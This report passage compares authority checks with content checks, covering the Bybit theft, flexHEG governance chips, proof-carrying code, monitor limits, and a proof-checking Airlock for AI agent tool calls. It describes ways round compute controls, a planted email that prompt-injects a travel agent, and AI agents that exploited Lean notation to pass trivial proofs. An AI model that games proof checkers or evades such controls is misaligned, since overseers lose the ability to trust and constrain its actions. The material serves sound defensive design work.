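The signers had some chance of noticing. They signed with separate hardware devices, which may have displayed parts of the real transaction, but mostly as long strings of code that looked much like the usual ones. One unusual setting let an outside program run with the wallet's own powers, but Bybit had approved a legitimate transaction with the same setting in January. Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* reports that the signers approved without checking the full details on the device.

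Bybit (2025) puts the loss at more than 400,000 ether and related tokens, worth over $1.5 billion. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) gives about the same value and attributes the theft to North Korea.

The wallet's program confirmed that the signatures were genuine and matched the transaction, so it carried the transaction out. The Safe Ecosystem Foundation (2025) reported that outside researchers had found no flaw in that program, which is believable because the theft didn't require one. Requiring five signatures would not have helped much if all five people had relied on the same altered page. A squadron's missile crews have a similar problem when they all receive the same misleading message.

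A content check, perhaps quite a short one, could have helped. Rivas and colleagues suggest a simpler wallet that could make only ordinary transfers, or an internal service that tested each transaction against preset policies. A rule that the wallet may never replace its own program would have blocked this theft, however many people had signed. The rule would have to be enforced where nobody could bypass it. Anyone holding the signed transaction could submit it to the network, as the attackers did, so a policy service that only monitored transactions would not have stopped the theft.

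Some designers want to apply the same lesson to AI agents. *Computation Is Not Authority* (Das, 2026) proposes holding an agent's action until two separate components have approved it. The first checks the action against the relevant policies and issues a permission for that action alone. The second sits where the action would take effect, such as in the payment system, and confirms that the action matches the permission. If an agent has permission to refund $500 to one customer, the permission no longer applies if the amount or the customer changes. Das describes a functioning software version, but the paper is an individual inventor's working draft, not an adopted standard.

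Tying permission to one exact action prevents someone from swapping in another action afterward. It would not have prevented the Bybit theft, because the signers had approved the exact transaction that enabled it. Das's design protects against that kind of mistake through the policies in its first component, which someone has to write.

### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

The most developed proposal for hardware that applies rules to AI computing is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, which Petrie and colleagues set out in 2025. It would place a second, simpler chip called a guarantee processor between the AI chip and the outside world. Both chips would sit inside an enclosure that erases the secret keys if it detects tampering. The enclosure could also destroy the AI chip, for example by blowing thousands of microscopic fuses.

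The guarantee processor could enforce operating licenses, which would make it an authority check. It could also hold a ruleset and block work that breaks it. For example, the rules might require any model trained with more than a certain amount of computing to include particular safety features, or forbid a powerful model from ever leaving the protected chips unencrypted. In the notation used earlier, the action *a* is the computing job, the specification *φ* is the ruleset, and the state *s* is whatever the guarantee processor can observe.

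That last part is difficult because a single AI chip in a large training run seems to be doing ordinary matrix multiplication, whatever the run is for. Petrie and Aarne's preferred design, the interlock, makes the guarantee processor the only route for data and instructions into the chip. The processor can then detect which chips exchange data and how much. This design follows Bellovin's advice about locks, and also has the advantage of not relying on the AI chip's reports about itself.

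The processor still has to interpret the traffic, for example by recognizing kinds of work from their patterns of power use, memory and communication. Ansari cites classifiers that identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy in cooperative data centers, but nobody has systematically tested them against people trying to fool them. A developer who can see the classifier's verdicts could keep adjusting a forbidden job until it passed.

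The alternative is to make developers declare each operation and then spot-check the declarations. Petrie and Aarne suggest that the guarantee processor should be able to repeat the work of one of the 192 main computing units on an Nvidia Blackwell chip. If it rechecks a random fraction *p* of the results and a developer has falsified *n* of them, the chance of missing every false one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 1/192 and *n* is 1,000, that chance is about 0.5 percent. Such checks give strong evidence about which calculations took place, but a developer with a harmful aim could pass them by declaring every calculation honestly.

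David Dalrymple's original idea was a chip that would apply an internationally agreed ruleset automatically, without needing to report anything to anyone. Petrie and colleagues concluded that this was probably infeasible, at least for early versions, partly because "malicious intent is not a technical property observable on-chip". *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) makes a similar point about human inspectors, who would find no physical traces in a data center that distinguish a permitted computation from a prohibited one.

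For this reason, much of the flexHEG proposal is about producing evidence instead of blocking work. The guarantee processor can attach signed receipts to results, and other processors can combine these into a broad claim, such as that a model took less than a stated amount of computing to train. This revives the aim of property-based attestation, for properties that a machine can measure. Producing evidence also requires less physical protection, since an enclosure that only shows signs of tampering is enough if inspectors visit. But the enclosure has to disable the chip before the owner can get in if it is to enforce a rule against an owner who no longer cares about getting caught.

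An early flexHEG prototype measures power use. Petrie and Aarne wanted full systems ready for large-scale use by 2027. But they estimated that new AI chips with the hardware built in would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older chips in frontier development, counting from when manufacturers began serious work. Even if manufacturers had begun in April 2025, when the proposal appeared, the earliest date would be around the end of 2028. Replacing the network card that connects each chip to the others might be faster. In April 2026 Ansari still classed the whole approach as needing research and development, so the 2027 target looks very optimistic.

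### The lock, the plane and the GPU

The idea behind rule-checking hardware was already central to the provable contracts that Tegmark and Omohundro proposed in 2023. Provable contracts generalize the "smart contracts" on networks such as Ethereum, which carry out a transaction when their coded conditions hold. A provable contract would control the actions of a drone, a laboratory machine or a GPU in the same way. Tegmark and Omohundro's examples of provably compliant hardware include a lock that needs the correct key, a plane that will not fly into buildings, and a GPU that will not run code without a proof that the code meets its specification.

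All three would comply with a specification, but the specifications concern different things. The lock's full specification is "open if and only if the key matches". Proving that the lock meets it proves that an authority check works properly.

The plane's specification is about the flight itself, so the plane should turn away from a tower whether the captain or a hijacker is at the controls. This content check can fail in ways the lock cannot, for instance if the plane's map is missing a new building.

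The GPU's specification is also about content, since the GPU tests the program, not the person who supplied it. For some properties this is easier than the plane's task, because the program is entirely inside the machine. No sensor has to observe it, and a proof can establish facts about how the code will run. But Tegmark and Omohundro want GPUs to run only programs that are safe for people, and a proof of that has to cover what happens after the output leaves the machine.

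Their definition also allows a provable contract to check cryptographic signatures. A GPU that ran any program signed by a safety agency could therefore count as provably compliant, although it would check only who approved the program and rely on the agency to have checked what the program does. "Provably compliant" describes how reliably a device applies its specification, so a buyer who hasn't read the specification learns little from the term.

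Tegmark and Omohundro cite the disputed story of the eight-zero launch code as a case of poor security that formal methods could help fix. But even if the story is true, engineers could have proved that the lock opened only for the correct code, and the proof would still have been valid with the code set to eight zeros. Tegmark and Omohundro also say it is "quite easy" to specify that nobody can enter a computer without valid credentials. They are right, but a system that met this specification would still have let in the thieves who robbed Bybit, because they had valid credentials.

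The hardware also has to match the proof. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, note that physical defenses are much harder to verify formally than software or the logical design of a chip. A mathematician can prove that a circuit diagram follows a rule, but someone has to test the enclosure physically to find out whether it can be drilled through.

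None of the 20 mechanisms that Ansari reviews is a chip that requires a proof of safety before running a program. Ciliberto and colleagues' travel contract applies the same principle in software, to bookings and payments. A GPU that requires such proofs for AI models in general is still only an idea.

### Rules about quantities

Some rules are about the computation itself, but checking them requires no understanding of its purpose. The clearest example is a limit on the amount of computing used to train a model. This is a content check because the result does not depend on who gives the order, and it requires only comparing the amount used with the limit.

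Governments already write rules like this. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on the makers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of AI computing. According to Ansari, enforcement relies on figures that companies report. The H100 has counters that track these operations, but Nvidia designed them for debugging. Firmware can access them, so a dishonest owner might be able to alter the readings.

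Counting is also harder than it sounds when thousands of chips work together. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. If each chip kept a single running total, A would add B's 3,000 to its own 2,000 and record 5,000, though the true figure is 3,000. Petrie and Aarne's solution is for each interlock to keep a separate entry for every chip that could have influenced its data:

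1. Each chip restarts with its memory cleared and its own count at zero.
2. When a chip sends data, its interlock attaches the full list of counts.
3. The receiving interlock merges the two lists, keeping the higher number for each chip.
4. The computing behind any result is at most the sum of the entries on its list.

For a cluster of a million chips, the list would take about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the data such chips routinely exchange.

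A developer could try to cheat by finishing one run just below the limit, saving the half-trained model, disguising it as ordinary data, and feeding it into a "new" run. The interlock cannot recognize a disguised model, but it can require that an auditor has inspected any large block of outside data, or that the data has existed for some time. With a limit of 10²⁶ operations and a three-month wait, reaching 10²⁷ this way would take more than two years, which makes the cheating too slow to be worthwhile.

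A rule might limit cluster size, for example by forbidding training across more than 16 GPUs. Guarantee processors enforce such a limit through encryption. Before a job starts, each processor gets a list of the chips it may communicate with, and encrypts its data so that only those chips can read it. If the list has a maximum length, nobody can join the chips into a larger group. The rule restricts what can be ordered, but the device enforces it by authenticating the other chips.

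A trusted server can also check a chip's location by sending it a challenge and timing the signed reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometers. The owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it seem nearer. This makes the check more reliable than the one in the portable missile launcher discussed earlier, which has to rely on a satellite signal. It still fails if someone extracts the chip's secret key and puts it in another device near the server. Ansari reports an estimate that a worldwide network of a few dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

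Like the flight sensor in a warhead, these checks rely on simple measurements, not forecasts. But a missile's path changes little from one flight to the next, while AI developers keep changing how they train models. A limit on fast connections between chips works only if training large models requires such connections. Companies have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, on computers spread across continents and linked at ordinary internet speeds. Those models are small by current standards, but if the method keeps improving, a chip owner could train a model that the limit was meant to prevent, even if the chips enforced the limit perfectly.

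## Checking each action against a specification by proof

A chip can enforce a limit on computing, cluster size or location because it can measure each of these. Many useful rules are harder to measure. For example, the rule "This program never reads another user's data" covers everything the program might do. In the 1990s computer scientists found a way for a device to enforce such rules without analyzing the program in depth. Whoever wants to run the program has to prove that it obeys the rule, and the device checks only the proof.

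### Proof-carrying code

*Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) addresses a problem with the kernel, the core program that controls a computer. Applications sometimes run their own code inside the kernel because it is faster there. One example is a packet filter, which picks out the network messages that an application should receive. But code inside the kernel could read or overwrite anything on the machine.

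The kernel could accept only code signed by someone it trusts. Necula, in *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997), calls this approach weak because it depends on "personal authority": even trusted people, and the compilers they write, can make errors or act maliciously. A signature is an authority check, and Necula wanted a content check. Proof-carrying code provides one in four steps:

1. The kernel's designer publishes a safety policy that defines what outside code may do.
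2. The code's author derives a logical statement from the code and the policy. If the statement is true, the code obeys the policy. The author finds a proof of it and attaches the proof to the code.
3. The kernel derives the same statement for itself and checks that the attached proof is valid.
4. If it is, the kernel runs the code as often as it likes without checking it again.

Necula and Lee give the example of a kernel that keeps a table with an entry for each application. Each entry holds a tag and some data. An application's code may read both parts of its own entry, but it may change the data only if the tag is not zero. If the code changes the data without checking the tag, its author cannot prove from the policy that the change is allowed, because the tag might be zero. If the code first checks the tag and skips the change when the tag is zero, the author has to prove only that the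 change is allowed when the tag is not zero. That is already a rule in the policy, so the proof is trivial. The kernel does not need to know what the application will use the data for.

The checker can be simple. Necula writes that a naive version of its core takes only a couple of pages of code. On 1996 computers, loading a packet filter and checking its proof took 1 to 3 milliseconds. The filters then ran about ten times as fast as equivalent ones written for the Berkeley Packet Filter, a common system that enforced safety by checking each filter's memory use as it ran.

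Changing a single character of signed code invalidates the signature, even if the change is harmless. If someone changes proof-carrying code and the proof still passes, the changed code also obeys the policy. The kernel therefore doesn't have to check who wrote the code or who handled it on the way. But a proof can't exclude unauthorized users, so a kernel meant to serve only certain users still needs an authority check.

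### Why the device cannot work out the answer itself

The kernel cannot, in general, determine whether a program obeys the policy just by examining it. This follows from Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in a 1951 doctoral dissertation. If some programs behave in a certain way and others don't, no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether it behaves that way.

For example, no procedure can always tell whether a program would ever email a passport to a stranger. Suppose one could. Take any program *P* that sends no email, and write a new program that runs *P* and then emails the passport to a stranger once *P* finishes. The new program sends the passport if and only if *P* finishes, so the procedure could tell whether any such *P* ever finishes. It has been known since Alan Turing's work in 1936 that no procedure can do this for all programs.

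The theorem implies that an automatic procedure that never approves a bad program must sometimes reject a good one or fail to answer. It is still possible to reach the right answer for a particular program, or for most programs that people write. Requiring a proof leaves this limit in place but moves the hard work, finding the proof, to the person who wants the program to run. The checker only has to confirm that each step of the proof follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule.

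However, the device also refuses safe programs that arrive without a proof. Some safe programs have a proof that nobody has found, and others have no proof at all. If every safe program had one, a computer could run any program while searching through all possible proofs, and it would eventually either see the program break the rule or find a proof that it never does. This would be a general procedure for deciding whether a program is safe, which Rice's theorem rules out. A proof requirement therefore favors "never" over "always", because it reliably stops forbidden actions but also stops some permitted ones.

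### What a monitor can enforce

Another approach is to have a monitor watch a program as it runs and stop it when it is about to break a rule. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) studies which rules such a monitor can enforce if it observes only the steps the program has taken so far, and not what the program will do later or would have done in other circumstances.

Schneider showed that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties. These are rules that something bad must never happen, where any violation becomes apparent after a finite number of steps. The table gives examples.

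| Rule | Can the monitor enforce it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Only people with permission may open a file | Yes | The monitor sees the attempt and can stop it |
| The program may not send messages after reading a file | Yes | The monitor only has to remember whether the program has read a file |
| The program's output must reveal nothing about a secret | No, except through a stricter rule | It depends on what the output would have been if the secret were different |
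| A customer who pays must get the service | No | The monitor can stop the seller from doing anything else, but cannot make the seller deliver |
| Nobody may wait more than a set number of seconds for a resource | No | The monitor cannot stop the clock |

A monitor that can only halt the program cannot enforce every safety property. The rule in the last row forbids a definite bad event, but halting the program does not prevent it. Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, in *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms*, later corrected problems in the earlier work and described more precisely what monitors can enforce. Monitors that can also insert actions can enforce some rules that are not safety properties.

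The two halves of the always/never rule differ in the same way, because a device that can only block actions can enforce "never" but not "always".

Proof-carrying code avoids these monitors' limitation because the proof covers everything the program could do, and the kernel checks it before the program starts. This works only if someone can analyze the program. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that software carrying such proofs will generally not consist of neural networks, whose inner workings look too messy to verify. Most AI agents run on neural networks, so requiring a proof about each action is more practical than requiring one about the agent.

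### One proof for each action

The system that Ciliberto and colleagues published in October 2026, introduced earlier through its travel contract, requires a proof for each action an AI agent takes with a tool. To book a hotel, for example, the agent must attach a proof that this particular booking will keep the contract. Nobody has to prove anything about the agent itself. A program called the Airlock checks the proof and performs the action only if the proof is valid.

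Before work begins, the parties agree on four things:

- The **state** is a record of the facts that matter to the contract, such as the money committed and the documents sent.
- The **constraint**, C, is the condition on the state that must hold at every moment.
- The **view** is the part of the state that the agent can see.
- Each tool has a **model** of what using it could do to the state.

The model of a tool T is a relation D. If the agent uses the tool with input *i* when the state is *s*, then D(*i*, *s*, *s*′) is true for every state *s*′ that could occur during the call, including intermediate states. The model has to cover every answer an outside service might give and any changes that other causes make during the call. It may include outcomes that never occur, but it must not leave out any that can.

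When the agent asks to use a tool, the Airlock writes down the statement that the agent has to prove, called the obligation. If *v* is what the agent sees, the obligation is:

for every active state *s* with View(*s*) = *v* and C(*s*):

[ there is some *s*′ with D(*i*, *s*, *s*′) ] and [ for every *s*′, if D(*i*, *s*, *s*′) then C(*s*′) ]

In words, the call must have at least one possible outcome, and every possible outcome must satisfy the constraint. This must hold in every state that the agent cannot rule out, given what it sees and given that the contract has held so far. This is the content check from the start of the report, with the call as the action *a* and the constraint as the specification *φ*, except that the agent may not know the exact state *s*, so its proof must cover every state it cannot rule out.

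The second bracket is the main test, which checks that every outcome the model lists for a call is acceptable. The first requires the model to list at least one outcome. Without it, a call with no listed outcomes would pass, because there would be nothing to check.

Hiding information from the agent makes proofs harder to find. Suppose the family had a budget of 2,000 euros but hid from the agent how much was already committed. The agent could not rule out that all of it was committed, so it could not prove that even a one-euro booking would fit. The Airlock would refuse every booking, including safe ones. In the actual contract, the agent sees all the task records, and only the passport's contents are hidden.

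A request goes through these steps:

1. The Airlock reads the state and publishes a numbered view.
2. The agent names a tool, an input and the view it relied on, and attaches a proof. It also says how many control steps the proof allows for.
3. The Airlock writes the obligation itself and runs the proof checker.
4. If the proof is valid and has not expired, the Airlock makes exactly that call, once. Otherwise nothing happens, and the agent gets an error message and can try again.

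Control steps are actions that the Airlock takes by itself between the agent's calls, such as waiting or closing the contract. They continue while the agent works on its proof and can change the state. The proof therefore has to cover every state that the allowed number of control steps could lead to.

The Airlock writes the obligation itself because an agent that could choose the wording could prove something irrelevant. Ciliberto and colleagues built their version with Lean, a programming language and proof checker. In a different system that accepted Lean proofs, AI agents exploited changes to the notation, which can make a trivially true statement look like the required one.

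### The travel contract in numbers

The travel agency's agent has to obtain a visa, as well as keep to the 2,000-euro limit and the minimum hotel rating of 7. The Airlock holds the passport and a separate 300 euros for the agency, which it releases when the job is done.

Let *b* be the total that the agent has committed so far, and let *q* be the most that a new booking could cost, including fees. Booking can raise the total to *b* + *q*, so the budget part of the obligation comes down to

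*b* + *q* ≤ 2,000.

The agent starts with no money committed. It asks for a rating of Hotel Aurora, gets an 8, and requests one night for up to 900 euros. Since 0 + 900 is less than 2,000 and 8 is more than 7, the agent can prove the obligation. The Airlock makes the booking and records 900 euros as committed.

The published example contains no booking that would break the budget. If the agent next asked for another hotel rated 8, at up to 1,200 euros, the total would be 2,100 euros and the inequality it must prove would be false. A correct checker would accept no proof of it, however clever the agent is. The agent would still have 1,100 euros left, so it could book the other two nights at 500 euros each and finish at 1,900.

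The Airlock adds the maximum price to the recorded total before it sends the payment instruction. If it waited for the bill, the agent could request the 1,200-euro hotel before the first charge arrived. The recorded total would still be zero, so the second booking would pass and the family would owe 2,100 euros.

A simpler system could enforce a fixed limit of 600 euros a night, which would also keep three nights under 2,000. But Ciliberto and colleagues point out that this limit would reject the 900-euro night even though the agent could make up for it with two cheaper ones. With proofs, the agent can divide the money freely, because each booking only has to keep the total within the overall limit.

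Later the agent reads the planted email and tries to send the passport to the address in it. According to the tool's model, this call could add that address to the passport's list of recipients. The obligation therefore reduces to proving that the address is on the approved list, which contains only the consulate. The address isn't on that list, so the Airlock blocks the call without having to recognize the email as an attack. The agent can't get around this by pasting the passport into an ordinary message, because it never receives the passport's contents.

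The table compares the Airlock with a system that checks only whether each request carries the hired agent's valid signature. Hotel Belvedere is the one that pays the agency a commission.

| Request | What the agent must prove | Airlock | Signature check alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book Aurora for up to 900 euros | 0 + 900 ≤ 2,000 and 8 ≥ 7 | Allows it | Allows it |
| Book a hotel rated 8 for up to 1,200 euros | 900 + 1,200 ≤ 2,000 and 8 ≥ 7 | Blocks it | Allows it |
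| Book Belvedere, rated 5, for up to 260 euros | The total stays within 2,000 and 5 ≥ 7 | Blocks it | Allows it |
| Send the passport to the address in the email | The address is on the approved list | Blocks it | Allows it |
| Collect the 300 euros before the visa is granted | All three nights are booked and the visa is granted | Blocks it | Allows it |

The signature check allows all five requests because the same authorized agent sent them. The family could require its own signature on each request, but then a person would be checking the content, and the family would lose much of the benefit of hiring an agent. The Bybit theft also showed that people sign requests they have not properly examined.

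The last row also protects the agency, because the family could not withhold payment for a finished job by refusing to sign. Once the hotels are booked and the consulate has granted the visa, the agent can prove that the job is done, and the Airlock can release the 300 euros without the family's approval.

### The assumptions behind the guarantee

Ciliberto and colleagues' main theorem is that the constraint holds at every moment from the start of the contract until it closes, whatever requests and proofs the agent sends. They prove it by induction. The contract starts in a state that satisfies the constraint. Any approved call or control step that begins in such a state satisfies the constraint throughout, so the next one begins in such a state too.

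The theorem depends on the first four assumptions in the table. If the fifth also holds, the parties can justify those four once, without studying each new agent.

| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| The checker accepts only valid proofs | A bug lets through a "proof" that 2,100 is less than 2,000 |
| The models cover everything the tools can do | The payment company charges a fee on top of the agreed maximum |
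| The control step starts the contract properly and keeps it within the constraint between calls | Charges build up while the agent is thinking |
| The Airlock follows its procedure exactly | Someone changes the price after the checker has approved it |
| The agent can act only through the Airlock | The agent has the payment password and pays a hotel directly |

None of these assumptions concerns the agent's honesty, intelligence or training. This is an advantage over relying on the agent to behave well, because a more capable or more hostile agent weakens the argument only if it can make one of the assumptions false. The proof protects people only if the records also match the world and the constraint expresses what the parties want.

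The third assumption takes some planning, as another of the paper's examples shows. A company lets an agent run computing jobs on rented machines within a budget *B*. The bill so far is *b*, the running jobs cost at most *r* per minute, and shutting them down takes *h* minutes. A rule that the bill must stay below *B* would not be enough, because costs continue during the shutdown. The constraint therefore sets aside money for stopping:

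*b* + *rh* ≤ *B*.

Suppose the budget is 1,000 euros, the bill is 900, the jobs cost 10 euros a minute, and a shutdown takes 5 minutes. Shutting down now could bring the bill to 950 euros, which is within the budget. The Airlock can let the jobs run for at most another 5 minutes before it has to start shutting them down.

The Airlock handles deadlines in a similar way. Like Schneider's monitor, it cannot stop time from passing, but it can act before a deadline. If the travel agent has not finished, the Airlock begins closing the contract by the 30-day deadline and refunds the 300 euros.

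The theorem does not guarantee that the family will get its trip. An Airlock that rejected every request would never break the budget or leak the passport. Ciliberto and colleagues therefore say that any test of the system should count completed tasks as well as violations.

### Attested software and hardware locks

Unlike a PAL, which is a hardware lock, the Airlock is software. The agent runs in a sandbox, an isolated part of the computer with no direct access to the payment passwords or the outside world. Before signing, both parties use remote attestation to confirm which version of the Airlock is running. Someone who controls the computer and can defeat these protections could install a checker that approves everything, or take the passwords and bypass the Airlock.

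Tegmark and Omohundro want the check in hardware, and a proof checker suits a chip well because it is small and its rules rarely change. But putting only the checker in a chip would achieve little, because other parts of the system write the obligation, record the state, and ensure that the approved action is the one performed. If those parts remained in ordinary software, an attacker could give the chip a true but irrelevant statement, get a genuine approval, and then perform a different action.

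The hardware would therefore have to cover the whole path from the request to the action. For a payment, the chip might hold the only key that the bank accepts. For a drone, the motors might respond only to commands that the chip has released.

Doing this would mainly add protection against the machine's owner. That matters a lot if a government wants to restrict what a company does with its own GPUs, but less for a family and a travel agency, who can ask a third party they both trust to run the Airlock. Hardware would not correct a tool model that left out a fee, and it could make mistakes in the checker harder to fix.

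Software also makes it easy to use several checkers at once, and recent versions of Lean have an option to do this. If the Airlock requires all of them to accept a proof, a false proof gets through only when every checker is wrong about it. The two strong links in a warhead rely on the same idea.

### The cost of finding proofs

In 1996 Necula and Lee could generate proofs for their packet filters automatically, but they called the difficulty of automating proof generation in general one of the most serious obstacles to wide use. Larger programs needed a great deal of human work. Tegmark and Omohundro cite seL4, a small operating system kernel that took "gargantuan effort" to prove correct.

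AI has quickly changed how proofs are produced. Tegmark and Omohundro report that in 2020 an OpenAI system proved 56.5 percent of theorems from Metamath, a library of formal mathematics. Two years later, a Meta system reached 82.6 percent. According to Ciliberto and colleagues, in 2026 Paraskevopoulou used a language model to develop a substantial machine-checked proof that a compiler is correct. A compiler translates programs into instructions a processor can run, so a proof about one is closer to what proof-carrying code needs than a proof in pure mathematics is. Ciliberto and colleagues have also published machine-checked Lean proofs for their own system.

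Writing formal proofs is an unusually good job for AI because a mistake does little harm. The checker rejects any invalid proof and the model can try again, whereas a person has to read a model's legal brief for errors. The agent can also hand the work to a separate AI system that specializes in proofs, and neither system has to be trustworthy.

Many actions need only simple proofs. For example, Lean's ordinary automation can prove that 900 + 500 is at most 2,000. Developers can also prove a general fact once, such as the most a payment tool can charge, and supply it with the tool so that agents can reuse it. Proofs are hard when the agent cannot see important facts or when a call has many possible outcomes.

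The 2026 results show that AI can now write long proofs about software, but they do not show how much overhead it would add to attach a proof to every action of a busy agent. Ciliberto and colleagues give no measurements of this overhead, but they propose measuring how long it takes to find and check proofs, how many requests expire before that is done, and how the total overhead compares with that of other safeguards.

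Speed may matter more than money. An AI travel agent can usually wait a minute for a proof, but a self-driving car that has to brake cannot. Giving the agent more time only partly solves the problem, because the proof must then cover everything that could change in the extra time. If a hotel room's price could rise by 10 euros a minute, an agent with 950 euros left could prove that a 900-euro room would fit its budget for the next five minutes, but not for ten.

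## What a specification can and cannot capture

A content check can work perfectly on the records it uses and still let harm through. When the Airlock accepts a proof that a hotel booking fits the budget, the proof is about a number in the Airlock's records, which may differ from what the family cares about, the money leaving its bank account.

### From the records to the world

Ciliberto and colleagues set out the conditions under which compliance with a contract means safety in the world. They write ρ(*w*, *s*) when the recorded state *s* is a valid description of the real situation *w*. The description can be partial or cautious. For example, a ledger that counts every booking at its maximum price is valid as long as real spending does not exceed the ledger's total.

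Two conditions then have to hold, on top of the earlier assumptions about the checker, the tools and the Airlock. Fidelity means that a record that describes the world when an action starts keeps describing it throughout the action. Adequacy means that the world is safe whenever a valid record of it complies with the contract:

if ρ(*w*, *s*) and C(*s*), then Safe(*w*).

For the travel budget, adequacy follows from arithmetic. Suppose the family has actually spent *a* and the recorded total is *b*. If the ledger is faithful, then *a* ≤ *b*, and if the contract holds, then *b* ≤ 2,000, so *a* ≤ 2,000.

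But Safe is also a formula that somebody has to write. A proof can establish that the contract guarantees Safe, but only the family can judge whether Safe covers everything they wanted.

Fidelity depends largely on facts outside the computer, such as whether the payment company respects its own price limits. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest that the parties record whether they have proved each such assumption, have a company's promise to maintain it, are reducing the risk through monitoring, or are accepting the risk. That is sensible, but a company's promise is much weaker support than a proof, and the whole guarantee is only as reliable as its least supported assumption.

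### Four ways a proved action can cause harm

The specification may omit a harm. Ciliberto and colleagues give the example of a contract that requires a flight and a hotel but does not require their dates to match. Suppose the agent books a flight for June 3 and a hotel from June 10. The bookings satisfy the contract, but the family can't use the trip. A contract's writers may also leave out harms on purpose, because an agreement can benefit both parties at somebody else's expense.

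The world model may be wrong. The travel agent's proofs rely on a model in which a hotel never charges more than the agreed maximum. Suppose the payment company adds a 2 percent currency fee that the model omits. If the agent commits the full 2,000 euros, the family pays 2,040. Every proof is still valid, and a cleverer agent or a stricter checker would not help, because both would use the same wrong model.

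The inputs may be false or out of date. If a hotel confirms a room on Monday and cancels it on Wednesday, the agent could still use Monday's confirmation on Thursday to prove that the trip is booked. The parties have to decide whether the record means that the hotel confirmed on Monday or that the family still has a room. If they want it to mean that the family still has a room, they also need a way to learn about cancellations.

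False inputs are a familiar problem in nuclear warning. In 2018 an employee of Hawaii's emergency agency pushed the wrong button and sent residents an alert about an incoming ballistic missile. Knight-Boyle reports that the agency took 38 minutes to send a text message correcting it. The military's own data correctly showed no missile, but a device that relied on the public alert would have had false input for longer than an intercontinental missile takes to arrive.

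Harm may also come from several actions that each pass a check. Suppose the family's agent can pay through two companies, and each checks that spending through it stays under 2,000 euros. If the agent spends 1,500 through each, both checks pass, but the family has spent 3,000. Ciliberto and colleagues would prevent this with a single limit on the sum of the two ledgers, which works if whoever writes the contract knows about both companies.

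Ruling out harmful combinations of actions is much harder when the actions combine in somebody else's system. In the discussion under *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, a 2024 essay by Andrew Dickson, one commenter imagined a program that sends a database server a series of ordinary requests. Each request is harmless, but together they trigger an unknown bug. A proof that the program will never do this would need a description of the server, including the bug, and of every other machine the program might reach.

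### The appointed expert

An AI model rates the family's hotels from photos and reviews, though a human reviewer could do the same job. Ciliberto and colleagues call this an expert, meaning a procedure that both sides agree on when they sign and whose verdict "counts as the truth".

When the agent proves that it may book Hotel Aurora, the part of the proof about quality amounts to this:

the agreed expert recorded a rating for Aurora, and that rating is at least 7.

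Comparing the rating with 7 is a content check, but the rating counts only if the appointed model gave it, so the content check includes an authority check. The Airlock must reject an 8 that the agent itself wrote in the record, even if the hotel deserves it, and must accept an 8 from the appointed model, even if the hotel is terrible. Ciliberto and colleagues acknowledge that the record shows which procedure gave the answer, not whether the answer is accurate.

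The expert checks content by looking at the hotel, or at least at pictures of it, but nobody checks the expert. Similarly, the officer who receives a signed certificate of legality relies on the signer's unchecked judgment.

An expert can also be manipulated. A hotel could write its description to please the model, or an agent could keep asking until it gets a favorable answer. If each attempt had a 10 percent chance of wrongly producing a rating of 7 or more, ten independent attempts would succeed about 65 percent of the time, since 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65. The travel contract prevents repeated asking from working by keeping the first answer for the same hotel and evidence. That also preserves a wrong first answer, so Ciliberto and colleagues suggest that a contract specify what new evidence would justify asking again. They also suggest testing a proposed expert on borderline and deceptive cases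 before anyone signs.

Two parties can reasonably appoint an expert to settle whether a hotel is nice, because they choose the expert together and bear most of the consequences if the expert is wrong. Civilians near a military target have no say in choosing the expert, but a mistake could harm them.

### Seven million deaths and 170 million lives

Greg Weaver's example of a proportionate nuclear strike, with 7 million Russian civilians killed and 170 million American ones saved, looks at first like something a machine could check. Let *K* be the number killed and *L* the number saved. A simple specification would be

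*K* ≤ *r* × *L*,

where *r* is the largest acceptable ratio of deaths to lives saved. With Weaver's numbers the ratio is about 0.04, or one death for every 24 lives. The law of armed conflict gives no value for *r*, so somebody would have to choose one. Most people who accept the comparison at all would probably accept this ratio, however, and the choice of *r* is not the worst problem.

The worst problem is *L*, because it compares what happens after the strike with what would have happened without it. Suppose a full Russian attack would kill 170 million Americans. Let *p* be the probability that Russia will attack if the United States doesn't strike first, and let *q* be the share of the Russian attack that the strike would prevent. Suppose also that Russia fires everything it has left in reply. Then, in millions:

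expected American deaths without the strike = 170*p*

expected American deaths with the strike = 170(1 − *q*)

*L* = 170*p* − 170(1 − *q*) = 170(*p* + *q* − 1)

The strike saves 170 million people only if *p* and *q* are both 1, meaning that Russia is certain to attack and the strike is certain to stop the whole attack. If *p* is 0.9 and *q* is 0.5, it saves 68 million. If *p* is 0.4 and *q* is still 0.5, *L* is −17 million, so the strike kills 7 million Russians and raises the expected number of American deaths. A proof checker could verify this arithmetic instantly, but any serious argument about the strike would be about the values of *p* and *q*.

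| Term | What a formal model could use | What people would still dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Russian civilians killed | Weapon yields, blast physics, population maps | Fallout, fires, and how many people find shelter |
| Americans at risk | The same, for Russian weapons | Which targets Russia would choose |
| Share of the attack prevented, *q* | Accuracy and reliability of American weapons | Where Russia's mobile missiles and submarines are |
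| Probability of a Russian attack, *p* | Warning data and intelligence reports | What Russian leaders intend, and how they would react to a strike |
| Acceptable ratio, *r* | A number, once somebody has chosen it | What the number should be |

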